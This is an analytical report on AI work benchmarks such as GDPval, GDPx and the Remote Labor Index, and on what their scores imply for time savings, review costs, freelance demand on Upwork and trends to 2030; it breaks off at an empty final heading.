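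The alternative is a test, also called GDPx, with 206 tasks in 11 fields: chip design, hardware design, software engineering, cybersecurity, biology, materials science, finance, law, quantitative trading, AI alignment and AI that improves itself. SemiAnalysis made the tasks with 14 specialist companies. The best model at launch in November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12.0%. By the end of the month, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had reached 16.4%. These scores somewhat understate the models' abilities, because safety filters sometimes block tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment.

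SemiAnalysis is right that a test giving concierges as much weight as software developers is a poor guide to which customers will pay for the most expensive models. But its claim about the first trillion dollars is only a forecast. SemiAnalysis also sells industry research and has its own benchmark to promote, which is a reason to be careful with its claims about which fields matter.

Even if the forecast is right, GDPx can't measure how much labor AI could replace across the economy. A perfect score wouldn't show that a model can handle customer complaints or run an office. US customer service representatives and office supervisors together earn about $231 billion a year, nearly as much as software developers do. Cheap models might replace many of these representatives and supervisors without any change in the top GDPx score.

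Revenue from the fields SemiAnalysis chose may not come from replaced labor either. US software developers, lawyers and financial analysts together earn about $416 billion a year. If SemiAnalysis means a trillion dollars of annual revenue, all of these wages would cover less than half of it. AI developers would also need customers in other occupations or countries, or to sell work that nobody is paid to do now, such as finding drugs that people would have missed. Selling this new kind of work could make AI companies very rich without replacing many workers.

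GDPx doesn't represent ordinary work within its fields either, because SemiAnalysis wanted tasks that current models usually fail. At launch, nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. Yet OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra quotes praise from Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, and from the trading firm Jane Street. AI can evidently be useful in a field while failing its hardest tasks, so a GDPx score of 12% doesn't mean AI can do 12% of the work.

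If a broad test had enough tasks in each field, researchers could weight its results by wages to estimate how much labor AI could replace, or by what customers are likely to spend to estimate revenue. GDPval's gold subset, with five tasks per occupation, is too small for this. Berkeley RDI plans to expand Agents' Last Exam to 5,000 tasks by the end of 2026, or about 90 per field. If the tasks are spread evenly, each field's score would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish fields where AI does most of the tested work from those where it does very little.

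## How much time and money a given score saves

GPT-5 made GDPval deliverables 90 times faster than experts and 474 times more cheaply. These ratios compare the model's running time and usage fees with the experts' hours and wages. They leave out the human work that goes into using a model, as Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) noted. When OpenAI's researchers added the work of checking each deliverable and redoing the ones that weren't good enough, GPT-5 made an expert only 1.12 times faster.

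### Checking the work and redoing the failures

Patwardhan and colleagues imagined an expert who gives a task to a model, reviews the result and does the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. H is the time the expert needs for the task, R is the time needed to review the model's deliverable, M is the model's running time, and w is the share of deliverables that are good enough. The model and the review take M + R every time, and a fraction 1 − w of the tasks also take H. The average time per task is therefore:

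T = M + R + (1 − w)H

For the gold tasks, H averages 404 minutes and R averages 109. M is about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5. The researchers used its win rate of 39% for w, so a deliverable counts as good enough only if it holds up against the professional's. The result is:

T = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The average task then takes 360 minutes instead of 404, which is 1.12 times faster and saves 44 minutes. The same formula applies to money. An expert's deliverable costs $361, a review costs $86 and a GPT-5 attempt costs about $0.76, so the average cost falls to $307, which is 1.18 times cheaper.

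Dividing the time saved by H gives a simpler rule:

share of time saved = w − (M + R)/H ≈ w − 0.28

Because an expert has to review the model's work, using the model saves time only if its win rate is above 28%. Each point above that saves 1% of the expert's time, or about four minutes. The model starts to save money at a win rate of 24%. GPT-4o's win rate was below both thresholds, so using it would have taken longer and cost more than having the expert work alone.

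Patwardhan and colleagues published the ratios for GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the table below. The other rows are calculated from later scores using their formula, assuming that a review still takes as long as it did in 2025 and that newer models run as fast and as cheaply as GPT-5.

| Model | Win rate | Average time per task | Times faster | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 464 minutes | 0.87 | 0.90 |
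| GPT-5 | 39% | 360 minutes | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% | 219 minutes | 1.85 | 2.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 175 minutes | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| A model that never fails | 100% | 114 minutes | 3.6 | 4.2 |

Even a model that never failed would make the expert only 3.6 times faster, because the expert would still review everything. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, compares this limit to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says the speedup of a whole job is limited by any part that can't go faster. A model that produced deliverables instantly would raise the limit only to 3.7.

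At GPT-5.5's score, review takes up more than 60% of the remaining time. Halving review time would save 55 minutes per task, and eliminating every remaining failure would save 61 minutes.

### Assumptions that make the savings look too small

The formula counts a losing deliverable as worthless, but about 82% of GPT-5's GDPval work was probably at least acceptable. If an employer accepted all of that work, w would be 0.82, and GPT-5 would make the expert about 2.2 times faster instead of 1.12 times.

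Even an unusable draft can save time if the expert can fix it. Lijo calculates that GPT-5's speedup could range from the published 1.12, if the expert has to redo every losing draft completely, to 3.56, if fixing one takes no time.

The formula also assumes that nobody reviews human work, which Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic. If all human work also needs a 109-minute review, including tasks redone after GPT-5 fails, the average task takes 513 minutes without AI and 426 minutes with it, which is 1.2 times faster. The effect of counting these reviews is probably smaller in practice, because a supervisor can check a familiar colleague's work more quickly than a stranger's.

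### Assumptions that make them look too large

Experts estimated how long their own tasks took, and other experts checked these estimates, but nobody timed the work. If the estimates are too long, the calculated savings are too large.

Using one average win rate for all tasks also inflates the savings, because models lost more often on long tasks, which take the most time to redo. Suppose half the tasks take two hours and half take 11.5 hours, and GPT-5 wins 49% of the short ones and 29% of the long ones. Its average win rate is still 39% and the average task still takes about 404 minutes, but the speedup falls from 1.12 to 1.04. If every review takes 109 minutes, a short task takes about 175 minutes with GPT-5 instead of 120, because the review alone takes almost as long as doing the task without the model. The employer would save more by using GPT-5 only for the long tasks, unless short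 deliverables are much quicker to review.

GDPval also considers an expert who keeps asking the model for new versions until one is good enough. On average this takes (M + R)/w, which is 291 minutes for GPT-5, or 1.39 times faster than working alone. But the calculation assumes that w, the chance of success, is 39% on every attempt, even after earlier attempts have failed.

At the other extreme, GPT-5 might always succeed on 39% of tasks and always fail on the rest. A second attempt would then be useless, and an expert who let the model try twice before taking over would need 429 minutes, longer than without AI. Real models are somewhere in between. On APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash passed 24% of tasks on an average attempt and 13.4% on all eight attempts. If every attempt had an independent 24% chance, it would pass all eight on only about one task in 90,000, so some tasks must suit the model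 better than others.

Patwardhan and colleagues argue that their calculation underestimates the savings from using the model, because an expert would improve the instructions after each failure and review the next version faster. That seems right when the original request was unclear, but better instructions wouldn't help much with a task the model can't do.

### Errors that reviewers miss

OpenAI's formula assumes that the reviewer catches every failure. Missing one makes the work look faster, because the expert doesn't redo the task, but a client or colleague gets the error. Lijo gives the example of two analysts who ask an AI for a one-page financial brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. The first checks the draft against company filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The second likes the draft and sends it to the client after six minutes, with two wrong figures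 still in it.

Lijo compares the two effects by dividing the time saved per task by the additional errors per task. The result is the longest an error can take to fix before the AI stops being worthwhile. Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes but made 0.245 more errors per task, so the AI was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than 47 minutes to fix, which would be true of few wrong answers given to a client.

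OpenAI's formula leaves out the cost of catastrophic errors. Just under 2% of GPT-5's deliverables were catastrophic. If reviewers caught nine out of ten of these, one would slip through in about 550 tasks. GPT-5 saved an average of $54 per task, or about $30,000 over 550 tasks, so the savings would disappear if that one error cost $30,000. A wrong diagnosis or a fraudulent recommendation could easily cost more. Experts also make catastrophic errors, so only the additional ones count against the AI.

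People also tend to accept what a computer suggests, which psychologists call automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on the legal duty to oversee AI, cites a randomized study of 40 clinicians who looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Reviewing a slide deck is a different task, but a tired manager could easily approve a polished deck in the same way.

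Even careful reviewers miss some errors. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, points out that a reviewer can look up a fabricated citation but can't tell from the brief that an important precedent is missing. Lawyers have no list of every relevant case, so finding the omission means doing the research again. For work like this, R is close to H, and using AI saves almost nothing if the work is checked properly. GDPval's omissions were often easier to spot because the request listed what the deliverable had to contain. The concierge's supervisor, for example, can compare the booking manual with the list of steps.

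Lijo also tested how a model's reputation affects checking, using AI reviewers instead of people. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed 40 financial briefs with nine figures each, and 30% of the briefs contained a planted error. The instructions set the time lost at three minutes per lookup and ten hours per missed error. When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it caught every planted error. When the instructions put the rate at 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs still had a wrong figure after review.

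The false reassurance saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but led to 135 minutes of later damage. The experiment is small, uses one reviewer model and doesn't show how people would behave. Still, every reviewer that looked up a line exposing the wrong figure corrected it, so these errors got through because the reviewers hadn't looked up those lines.

### How long a review should take

The 109 minutes in OpenAI's calculation may be a poor estimate of how long an ordinary review takes. It is the average time graders took on their first look at a task. A manager wouldn't have to rank deliverables or explain the ranking in writing, but also wouldn't have a professional's version for comparison.

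The right amount of checking also depends on how often the model makes mistakes. In Lijo's mathematical model, finding an error that is present takes κ minutes on average, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). A missed error costs c minutes later, and a found one costs r minutes to repair. If a fraction q of drafts contain an error, the checking time that wastes the least time overall is:

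V = κ × ln(q/q₀), where q₀ = κ/(c − r)

If q is below q₀, checking isn't worthwhile. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, c is 600 and r is 10, so q₀ is 0.85%. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% of drafts contain an error, and less than one minute if 1% do. In both cases, 0.85% of the final documents contain an error. A better model therefore saves review time without reducing errors in the final documents, until its error rate falls below 0.85% and checking stops.

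If this is right, the 3.6-fold limit in the table is too low for future models, because people will spend less time checking their work. But better models' errors may also be harder to find, which would raise κ and lengthen the reviews.

An employer also needs evidence before cutting back on reviews. Lijo calculates that someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. A large accounting firm could do that in a few weeks, but a small one might take years.

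AI can shorten the review itself. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an AI assistant for people who check whether court cases meet the legal requirements for a default judgment, which a court can grant when the defendant doesn't respond. The assistant cut the average review time per requirement by over 25% and raised accuracy by 6%. The reviewers checked filings against a fixed list, so the result may not carry over to open-ended work. If AI also cut the review time for GDPval deliverables by 25%, GPT-5.5's speedup would rise from 2.3 to about 2.7, and the limit for a perfect model from 3.6 to 4.7.

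Reviewers can also become a bottleneck. If each review takes 109 minutes, one person can check about four deliverables in an eight-hour day, while an AI model can produce hundreds. *Queue & AI* (2026) models an office in which drafts wait for human attention and the errors that reviewers miss come back later as more work. In such an office, faster drafting can slow down all the work, and the company would gain more from another reviewer than from a better AI model.

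### Savings that researchers have measured

OpenAI calculated its speedups with a formula, and nobody timed experts doing GDPval tasks with a model's help. Studies that did time people have found mixed results. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) compared experts working alone, experts using AI, and an AI system working alone, on tasks that took an expert a little under an hour. Experts using AI took 23% less time, but the margin of error runs from 5% more time to 46% less. The AI system alone took 87% less time. About three-quarters of that 87% saving therefore came from removing the expert, which an employer can do only if no expert needs to check the AI's output.

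For programming, Lijo reanalyzed data from METR, a research group that evaluates AI. Experienced developers who used AI tools in early 2025 took 19% longer on a typical task and 24% more hours in total. They misjudged their speedup by about 40 percentage points, so surveys that ask workers how much time AI saves them may be far off. In METR's follow-up late that year, returning developers worked 18% or 25% faster with AI, depending on the averaging method. Only nine developers returned, and METR warned that selection could have biased the result. Models have improved so much since then that neither result is a good estimate of AI's effect today.

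### What the models cost to run

GPT-5's attempts at GDPval cost less than a dollar, so its price hardly mattered. Newer models can be much more expensive on long tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (June 2026) reported an average of more than $31 per task for Claude Fable 5 and about $0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each AA-Briefcase task involves hundreds of files, including emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts, so it probably costs more than a typical GDPval task would.

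If every GDPval attempt cost $31 and the win rate were 85%, AI would make the work 2.1 times cheaper instead of 2.6 times. The $86 review would still cost almost three times as much as the attempt. Prices for similar performance also differ widely. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on its general index of AI ability, but GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26 per task and Claude Fable 5.1 cost $7.63.

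Running time has grown too. Claude Opus 4.8 took about 24 minutes per AA-Briefcase task, and Artificial Analysis's (2026) speed measurements imply 25 to 30 minutes for Fable 5. OpenAI's formula counts running time as the expert's time, which made little difference when GPT-5 took less than five minutes. With a 24-minute wait and a win rate of 85%, the speedup is 2.1 if the expert just waits and 2.4 if the expert does something else meanwhile.

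On AA-Briefcase, even Fable 5 met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. If w is set to 0.03 to match, using AI would waste time according to OpenAI's formula. AI could still save time if a person can quickly fix a draft that meets most of the requirements, but the benchmark doesn't measure how long that takes.

### Trying AI first on a freelance project

The same reasoning shows when a client should let AI attempt a project before hiring a freelancer. If the freelancer charges F, the attempt costs A and the AI succeeds with probability p, then trying AI first costs A + (1 − p)F on average, before any checking. This is cheaper than F only if:

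F > A/p

In the Center for AI Safety's July runs of the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects with a budget of up to $150 each. If each attempt used the whole budget, trying Fable 5 first would save money only on projects priced above about $950. For Opus 4.8, which completed 8.3% with a budget of $50, the threshold is about $600. The median project cost $200, so most projects would fall below both thresholds.

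But the budgets were ceilings, and the average attempt must have cost less. The Center didn't publish the actual spending, so it's unclear whether trying Fable 5 first would have saved money on a typical project. If Fable 5 had averaged $31 per project, as it did on AA-Briefcase, its threshold would have been $196, just below the median price. Its actual average cost could have been higher, because the July agents revised their work repeatedly for an AI critic.

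Checking adds to the cost. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators took an average of 11.4 minutes, which costs about $9 at GDPval's average rate for reviewers. That would raise Fable 5's threshold at the full budget only from $950 to about $1,000. But a client would probably take longer, because they have no freelancer's version to compare the work with and must look at all of it before accepting it.

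Suppose instead that a careful check costs $86, as in GDPval, whether the work comes from AI or a freelancer. The thresholds at full budget become about $1,410 for Fable 5 and $1,550 for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was the better choice when checking was free, but Fable 5 is better once a check costs more than about $61. Fable 5 costs three times as much per attempt, but it fails less often, so the client pays for fewer checks of failed work.

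A client can also do better than these averages by choosing projects that suit AI. If a model succeeded on half of all sound-editing jobs, the threshold at a $150 budget would be $300, not counting the cost of checking. The success rates published by Mazeika and colleagues and the Center combine all kinds of projects, so a client would have to learn from experience which ones to try.

Fable 5.2's success rate of 41.3% improves the odds for every kind of project. At $150 per attempt, its threshold before checking would be about $360. If an attempt cost $31, the threshold would be $75. A careful $86 check of all work would raise that to about $200, the median price of a project.

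## Whether test scores predict what businesses buy

A test has predictive validity if its scores correlate with a later outcome. A university entrance exam, for example, has it if students with higher marks do better in their courses. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are useful for forecasting revenue only if higher scores correlate with more paid use of AI or less spending on human workers. OpenAI has compared GDPval scores with business use. For the Remote Labor Index, the nearest evidence comes from Upwork, the source of most of its projects.

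### Business use of ChatGPT

In December 2026, Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar of OpenAI studied how business customers use the company's large reasoning models, which they call frontier models. The customers used either ChatGPT Business, a self-service plan, or ChatGPT Enterprise, which companies buy by contract. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports that weekly frontier-model requests per active user rose 3.5-fold between April 20 and November 22, while requests to all models rose 1.4-fold. The frontier models' share of requests therefore grew about 2.5-fold, and most of the rise in their use came from people choosing them more often rather than making more requests overall.

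Engineers and IT staff used frontier models more than administrative and sales staff did, but at least one of the gaps was small. The share of messages that the average user in a research department sent to frontier models was 1.18 times the average business user's share.

Mokski and Sarkar then asked whether use had grown fastest where the models had improved most. For each of 19 departments, they compared GPT-5.6's gain on GDPval with the proportional growth in the frontier models' share of use. The correlation was 0.34, which means that a linear relationship with the GDPval gains accounts for about 12% of the variation in growth between departments.

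Nineteen departments are too few to measure a correlation well. The usual 95% interval comes from Fisher's transformation:

artanh(0.34) ± 1.96/√(19 − 3) = 0.354 ± 0.490

Converted back to a correlation, the interval runs from −0.14 to 0.69. If GDPval gains were unrelated to usage, a sample of 19 departments would show a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.34 about 15% of the time. OpenAI would need about 34 departments for a correlation of that size to be significant at the conventional 5% level.

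The true relationship could also be stronger than 0.34, because noise in either measure pulls a correlation toward zero. If Mokski and Sarkar used GDPval's 220 gold tasks, they calculated each department's gain from only about 12 tasks. Repeating the comparison for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 would help more than refining this one. For now, the result is weak evidence that GDPval predicts which departments will use better models. Mokski and Sarkar write that benchmarks "may be useful tools for forecasting usage" but that they omit many of the influences on it.

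### Requests, revenue and replaced labor

Even a strong correlation with requests would not answer the revenue question. A company that pays a fixed price per employee pays the same whether its staff send ten requests a week or 35, and the extra requests only raise OpenAI's costs. Requests can also rise because a user has to ask three times to get a usable answer. The study counts requests only from people who are still employed, so a sales department that doubled its use and kept everyone would look the same as one that doubled its use per person and halved its staff.

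A count of requests also treats a one-line question and a day's work as equal, although delegating a day's work is much closer to replacing labor than asking for advice is. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, examines the size of requests to Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. In the first half of 2026, the number of active users grew more than fivefold, while the share of individual users who had sent at least one request that would take an experienced person over eight hours grew nearly tenfold.

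Output also doesn't measure how much labor AI replaces. Johnston and colleagues report that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times more text with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 than in November 2025, but this doesn't mean OpenAI needs a thirteenth as many lawyers. All the researchers on both studies were OpenAI employees or paid contractors, and OpenAI benefits from growing demand for its best models. An outside study could make the comparison a revenue forecast needs, between what customers pay OpenAI and what they pay people.

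### What clients post on Upwork

Freelance work is a good place to look for such effects because, as Ramp's *AI's first substitution* points out, a company can let a freelancer's contract expire and post no new one, without severance pay or a human resources process. Ramp sells expense management software, so it can see what its customers spend.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork researchers, compares what people use ChatGPT for with what clients post on Upwork. An AI model sorted 36,896 personal and work conversations from individual ChatGPT accounts, dated between January 2025 and June 2026, into Upwork's categories of work. Content writing made up 14.5% of the conversations but only 1.3% of recent job posts. Video and animation made up 1% of conversations and 10% of posts.

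To see whether ChatGPT was drawing work away from Upwork, Chin and colleagues divided each category's share of ChatGPT use in late 2025 by its share of Upwork posts in early 2023. If ChatGPT were simply replacing freelancers, categories with a high ratio would have lost share on Upwork and those with a low ratio would have gained. Of the 63 categories, 43 fit this pattern, compared with the roughly half expected by chance. Six had a high ratio but gained share, and 14 had a low ratio but lost share.

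If anything, the method understates the pattern. Both the ratio and the growth use the 2023 share as their denominator, so a category that happened to be small in early 2023 would look both heavy in ChatGPT use and fast-growing on Upwork, which works against the result. On the other hand, the conversations come from consumer accounts and include personal writing, such as wedding speeches, that few people would have hired a freelancer to do.

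In the most recent comparison, from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, mobile development gained the most share, at 2.3 percentage points, followed by video and animation at 1.4. Web development lost the most, at 2.0 points, followed by web and mobile design at 0.7 and content writing at 0.6. Because the total has been shrinking, a category can gain share and still lose work.

### Budgets for AI-related projects

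The finding that suits both companies best is that clients offered about 52% more for fixed-price projects involving AI than for other projects in the same category and month. A project counted as involving AI if the client asked for AI skills, required AI tools or wanted someone to improve AI output.

Most of this gap comes from bigger projects rather than higher rates. Freelancers on AI-related contracts worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days, while posted hourly rates for that work were only about 1.5% higher. Chin and colleagues suggest a rebound effect, in which cheaper production leads clients to try more versions or attempt something more ambitious. That is plausible, but they also say the comparison isn't causal. Clients with large budgets may be more likely to ask for AI.

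The 52% also doesn't mean that budgets have risen over time. According to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese report on the freelance market, Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production grew 90% in the year to early 2026, while average income per contract fell 13%. Those figures imply that total income from this work still rose by about 65%.

### Fewer contracts and cheaper freelancers

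Siddiq and Zhang (2026), two UCLA researchers who work for neither company, tracked freelancers instead of job posts. Their paper, *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, covers 49,610 people on Upwork who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They used a difference-in-differences design, comparing how contracts changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 across categories with different exposure to AI. If contracts for translators and photographers had followed parallel trends before the release, and translators then lost more work, the difference is the estimated effect of AI.

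The exposure scores are ratings rather than test results. They give the share of an occupation's tasks on which a language model alone could halve the time without lowering quality. Photography scores 0.02, accounting 0.20 and legal translation 0.80.

Demand for freelancers in the most exposed categories fell by about 7.0% relative to unexposed ones. The gap was 9.6% in the last four quarters, so it was still widening more than three years after the release. The main estimate implies a loss of only about 2% for a freelancer of average exposure.

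The 7% fall is probably a slight underestimate. Because freelancers had no contracts in 52% of the quarters, Siddiq and Zhang measured demand as the logarithm of one plus the number of contracts. For someone who usually gets two contracts a quarter, a 7% fall in "one plus two" is 0.21 contracts, or about 10% of that person's work. The sample also leaves out people who had closed their accounts by March 2026, who may have lost the most. But it leaves out newcomers too, and they may have won some of the lost contracts.

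Siddiq and Zhang also studied how clients choose freelancers by predicting each freelancer's contracts from four groups of information: self-description, credentials, reputation and hourly rate. They ran the prediction with all 16 combinations of these groups and averaged how much each group added to the prediction. Relative to unexposed categories, the combined contribution of self-description, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8% in the most exposed categories, while the contribution of hourly rate rose by 1.1%.

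The fall is partly a result of the method, because the four contributions have to add up to predicted demand, which fell. The method doesn't force the rise in price. Price had also moved slightly before ChatGPT, by about a seventh of the later effect. UCLA Anderson Review adds that, by the end of the period, cheaper freelancers in the most exposed jobs were winning 7.9% more contracts. It also notes that the researchers can't fully separate a change in clients' preferences from a change in the jobs posted.

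If clients see freelancers as interchangeable once everyone has AI, they may see AI developers the same way, which would push prices down. Ratings of what AI could do correctly predicted the direction of demand, but even where a language model could speed up 80% of the tasks, freelancers lost only about a tenth of their work compared with people in unexposed fields.

### What Upwork told investors

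Upwork has reported a sharper effect on small jobs. According to Huxiu, management said on the earnings call for the first quarter of 2026 that AI was hurting activity on contracts of $500 or less. A client who once paid $100 for a job such as translating an ordinary document or designing a poster can now do it with a chatbot.

After the second quarter, Upwork cut its 2026 revenue forecast from $760–790 million to $730–750 million. PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand* quotes the assumption behind the new forecast, "a heightened pace of AI-related automation and no improvements in the labor market". The shares fell roughly 20% in after-hours trading. Upwork also blamed changes to Google search that sent it fewer new clients, so the cut of about 4.5% can't all be attributed to AI replacing labor.

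A company has little reason to exaggerate a threat to its own business, though its managers may find it easier to blame AI for weak results than to blame their mistakes. The joint study with OpenAI emphasizes larger budgets and a continuing role for freelancers, while the forecast to investors assumes faster automation. Both can be true because small jobs can disappear while large ones grow.

Huxiu also reports counts by the data firm Vollna, which show that posts fell in 11 of 12 main categories in 2025, with falls of 32% in writing, 27% in IT and networking and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, entry-level posts fell 29.3% and all posts fell 19.1%. These falls are much larger than Siddiq and Zhang's 7%, mainly because Siddiq and Zhang compare exposed categories with unexposed ones. That comparison cancels out any slump that hits every category, whether from AI, a weak economy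 or lost search traffic.

The supply of freelancers may also be growing. In a survey of 2,400 skilled US knowledge workers, Upwork (2026) found that 38% now freelance, up from 28% a year earlier. If many of them use the site, more people are competing for fewer posts, and clients could bargain harder over price even without AI.

### Whether demand fell where AI passes the tests

Outsiders can't calculate a counterpart to OpenAI's 0.34 for the Remote Labor Index without its success rates by category, but they can make a rough comparison. The table compares the tests' findings with the change in each category's share of Upwork posts from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. The last column combines these shares with Vollna's figure of a 19.1% fall in all posts, assuming that it covers the same period.

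| Work | AI in the tests | Change in share of posts | Estimated change in number of posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | So good that the Remote Labor Index left it out | −31% | −44% |
| Data analysis | Some early successes | −27% | −41% |
| Art and illustration | Some early successes with generated images | −11% | −28% |
| 3D modeling | Crude or misshapen models | +3% | −17% |
| Video and animation | Better by July 2026, but still flawed | +16% | −6% |
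| Mobile development | High scores on SWE-Lancer's software jobs | +41% | +14% |

Clients cut back most on writing and data analysis and least on video. Apart from software, this is the order the tests would predict. The estimates suggest that even video work shrank, which Upwork's shares alone would not show.

Software doesn't fit this pattern. AI writes code well for both websites and phone apps, yet web development lost more share than any other category and mobile development gained the most. Perhaps cheaper coding has persuaded more clients to commission apps, while people who want a simple website now make one themselves. This is only a guess, but it shows why we can't tell from a high score whether demand will fall. When AI makes a product cheaper, clients may spend less on the same amount or buy much more of it.

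### When the client settles for less

Upwork reported the damage to small contracts in early 2026, when the best agent completed only about 4% of Remote Labor Index projects, whose median price was $200. If clients replaced freelancers with AI only when it could do the whole job equally well, a 4% success rate should have had almost no effect.

The index's omission of writing explains part of this, but clients also don't have to apply the evaluators' standard. Suppose a logo from a freelancer is worth $250 to a shop owner and costs $200, so buying it leaves the owner $50 better off. An AI logo is plainly worse and worth only $100, but it costs $5 and leaves the owner $95 better off. The owner chooses the AI, although an evaluator would reject its logo. In general, a client prefers AI when

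V(AI) − A > V(human) − F

where V is what each version is worth to the client, A is the cost of the AI attempt and F is the freelancer's fee. The Remote Labor Index tests whether V(AI) is at least as high as V(human), which is a stricter condition whenever AI is cheaper.

The client can also do some of the work. A shop owner can ask an AI for 20 logos, pick one and fix the lettering. Chin and colleagues suggest that people now draft blog posts and product descriptions themselves with ChatGPT. For all these reasons, the automation rate may understate how many commissions freelancers lose. A survey of clients who have stopped posting jobs could show how many accepted a worse version, how many did the work themselves with AI's help and how many dropped the project.

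When companies replace freelancers with AI, AI developers gain much less revenue than the freelancers lose. In *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026), Ryan Stevens of Ramp tracked thousands of companies' spending on freelance marketplaces and AI developers. The companies most exposed to AI replaced each dollar of freelance labor with about three cents of AI spending. The paper also puts the cost savings at 20- to 25-fold, which would imply four to five cents of AI spending per dollar. Stevens cautions that this substitution doesn't mean AI reduces the total demand for labor, because companies may hire other people to set up and run the AI.

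Slashdot's *New Study Tracks How Businesses Quietly Replaced Freelancers With AI Tools* reports that freelance marketplaces' share of the companies' spending fell from 0.66% in late 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while AI developers' share rose from zero to 2.85%. Even if AI caused the whole fall in freelance spending, replacing it at five cents of AI per dollar would take only 0.026% of total spending, or less than 1% of what these companies paid AI developers. They must have bought nearly all of their AI for other purposes. Ramp's customers may not be typical, but their payments suggest that freelancers can lose much of their work while AI developers earn very little from replacing labor.

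## Extending the score trends to 2030

The best Remote Labor Index score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Very different curves fit the published scores equally well, so any extension of the trend to 2030 is uncertain. The dates below come from simple arithmetic on those scores, not from forecasts by the test's makers.

### A straight line and an S-curve

In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about eight months after Mazeika and colleagues had reported 2.5% for the best agent at launch. A straight line through those two scores rises by:

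(15.8 − 2.5)/8 ≈ 1.66 percentage points a month

The line takes about 21 months to rise the 34.2 points from 15.8% to 50%, which it reaches in spring 2028. It takes about 45 months to rise the 74.2 points from 15.8% to 90%, which it reaches in spring 2030.

A straight line can't be right forever, because no score can pass 100%. A common alternative is the logistic curve, which is shaped like an S. It rises slowly near 0%, fastest at 50% and slowly again near 100%. If p is the automation rate and t is the time in months, the logarithm of the odds rises at a constant rate k:

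ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + kt

The log-odds rose from −3.66 at launch to −1.67 in July, eight months later, so k is (3.66 − 1.67)/8, or about 0.25 a month. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, which the curve reaches 1.67/0.25 ≈ 7 months after July. A score of 90% has log-odds of 2.20, which it reaches (1.67 + 2.20)/0.25 ≈ 15.5 months after July. The S-curve therefore reaches 50% in early 2027 and 90% in late 2027. The straight line reaches 90% more than two years later.

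The line was closer to the best published score in early October, but the S-curve was closer six weeks later. For early October, the line predicts 21% and the S-curve 28%, and the best score was 21.3%. For mid-November, the line predicts 23% and the S-curve 35%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. Developers release models at irregular intervals, and some models improve much more than others, so no smooth curve will predict the next score well.

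### What the November score changes

The table shows the same calculation using the scores from launch and November, taken as 12.5 months apart. It also includes an S-curve that levels off at 60%, which might happen if the other 40% of projects need skills that models don't acquire.

| Curve through 2.5% and 41.3% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% | Score in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve up to 100% | December 2026 | September 2027 | 94% |
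| Straight line | February 2027 | March 2028 | 79% |
| S-curve up to 60% | February 2027 | Never | 59% |

With one new score added, the straight line reaches 90% two years earlier, while the S-curve reaches it less than two months earlier.

The projection for 2030 depends much more on the shape of the curve than on the exact value of the latest score. Varying Fable 5.2's score across its margin of error changes the date when the S-curve reaches 90% only between July and November 2027. If the ceiling is 60% instead of 100%, the curve never reaches 90%.

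The scores so far give almost no evidence of where they will level off. Models have presumably completed the easier projects first, and the 141 that Fable 5.2 failed may include some that need quite different abilities. The Center for AI Safety gives playtesting a real-time game as an example of work that models still can't do. If a tenth of the projects needed such abilities, scores would stall near 90% until models acquired them.

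Even a competent freelancer might not score 90%, because they would sometimes do worse work than the one the client hired. The published results don't include a second freelancer's attempts at the same projects, so nobody knows what score would count as human level.

The changed test conditions also distort the trend, though probably by less. If the better conditions introduced in July would have doubled the launch score to 5%, the S-curve would reach 90% in late November 2027 instead of early September. But this kind of boost is hard to repeat, because testers can't raise Fable 5's July budget much further before the AI costs more than a typical freelancer.

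### GDPval near its ceiling

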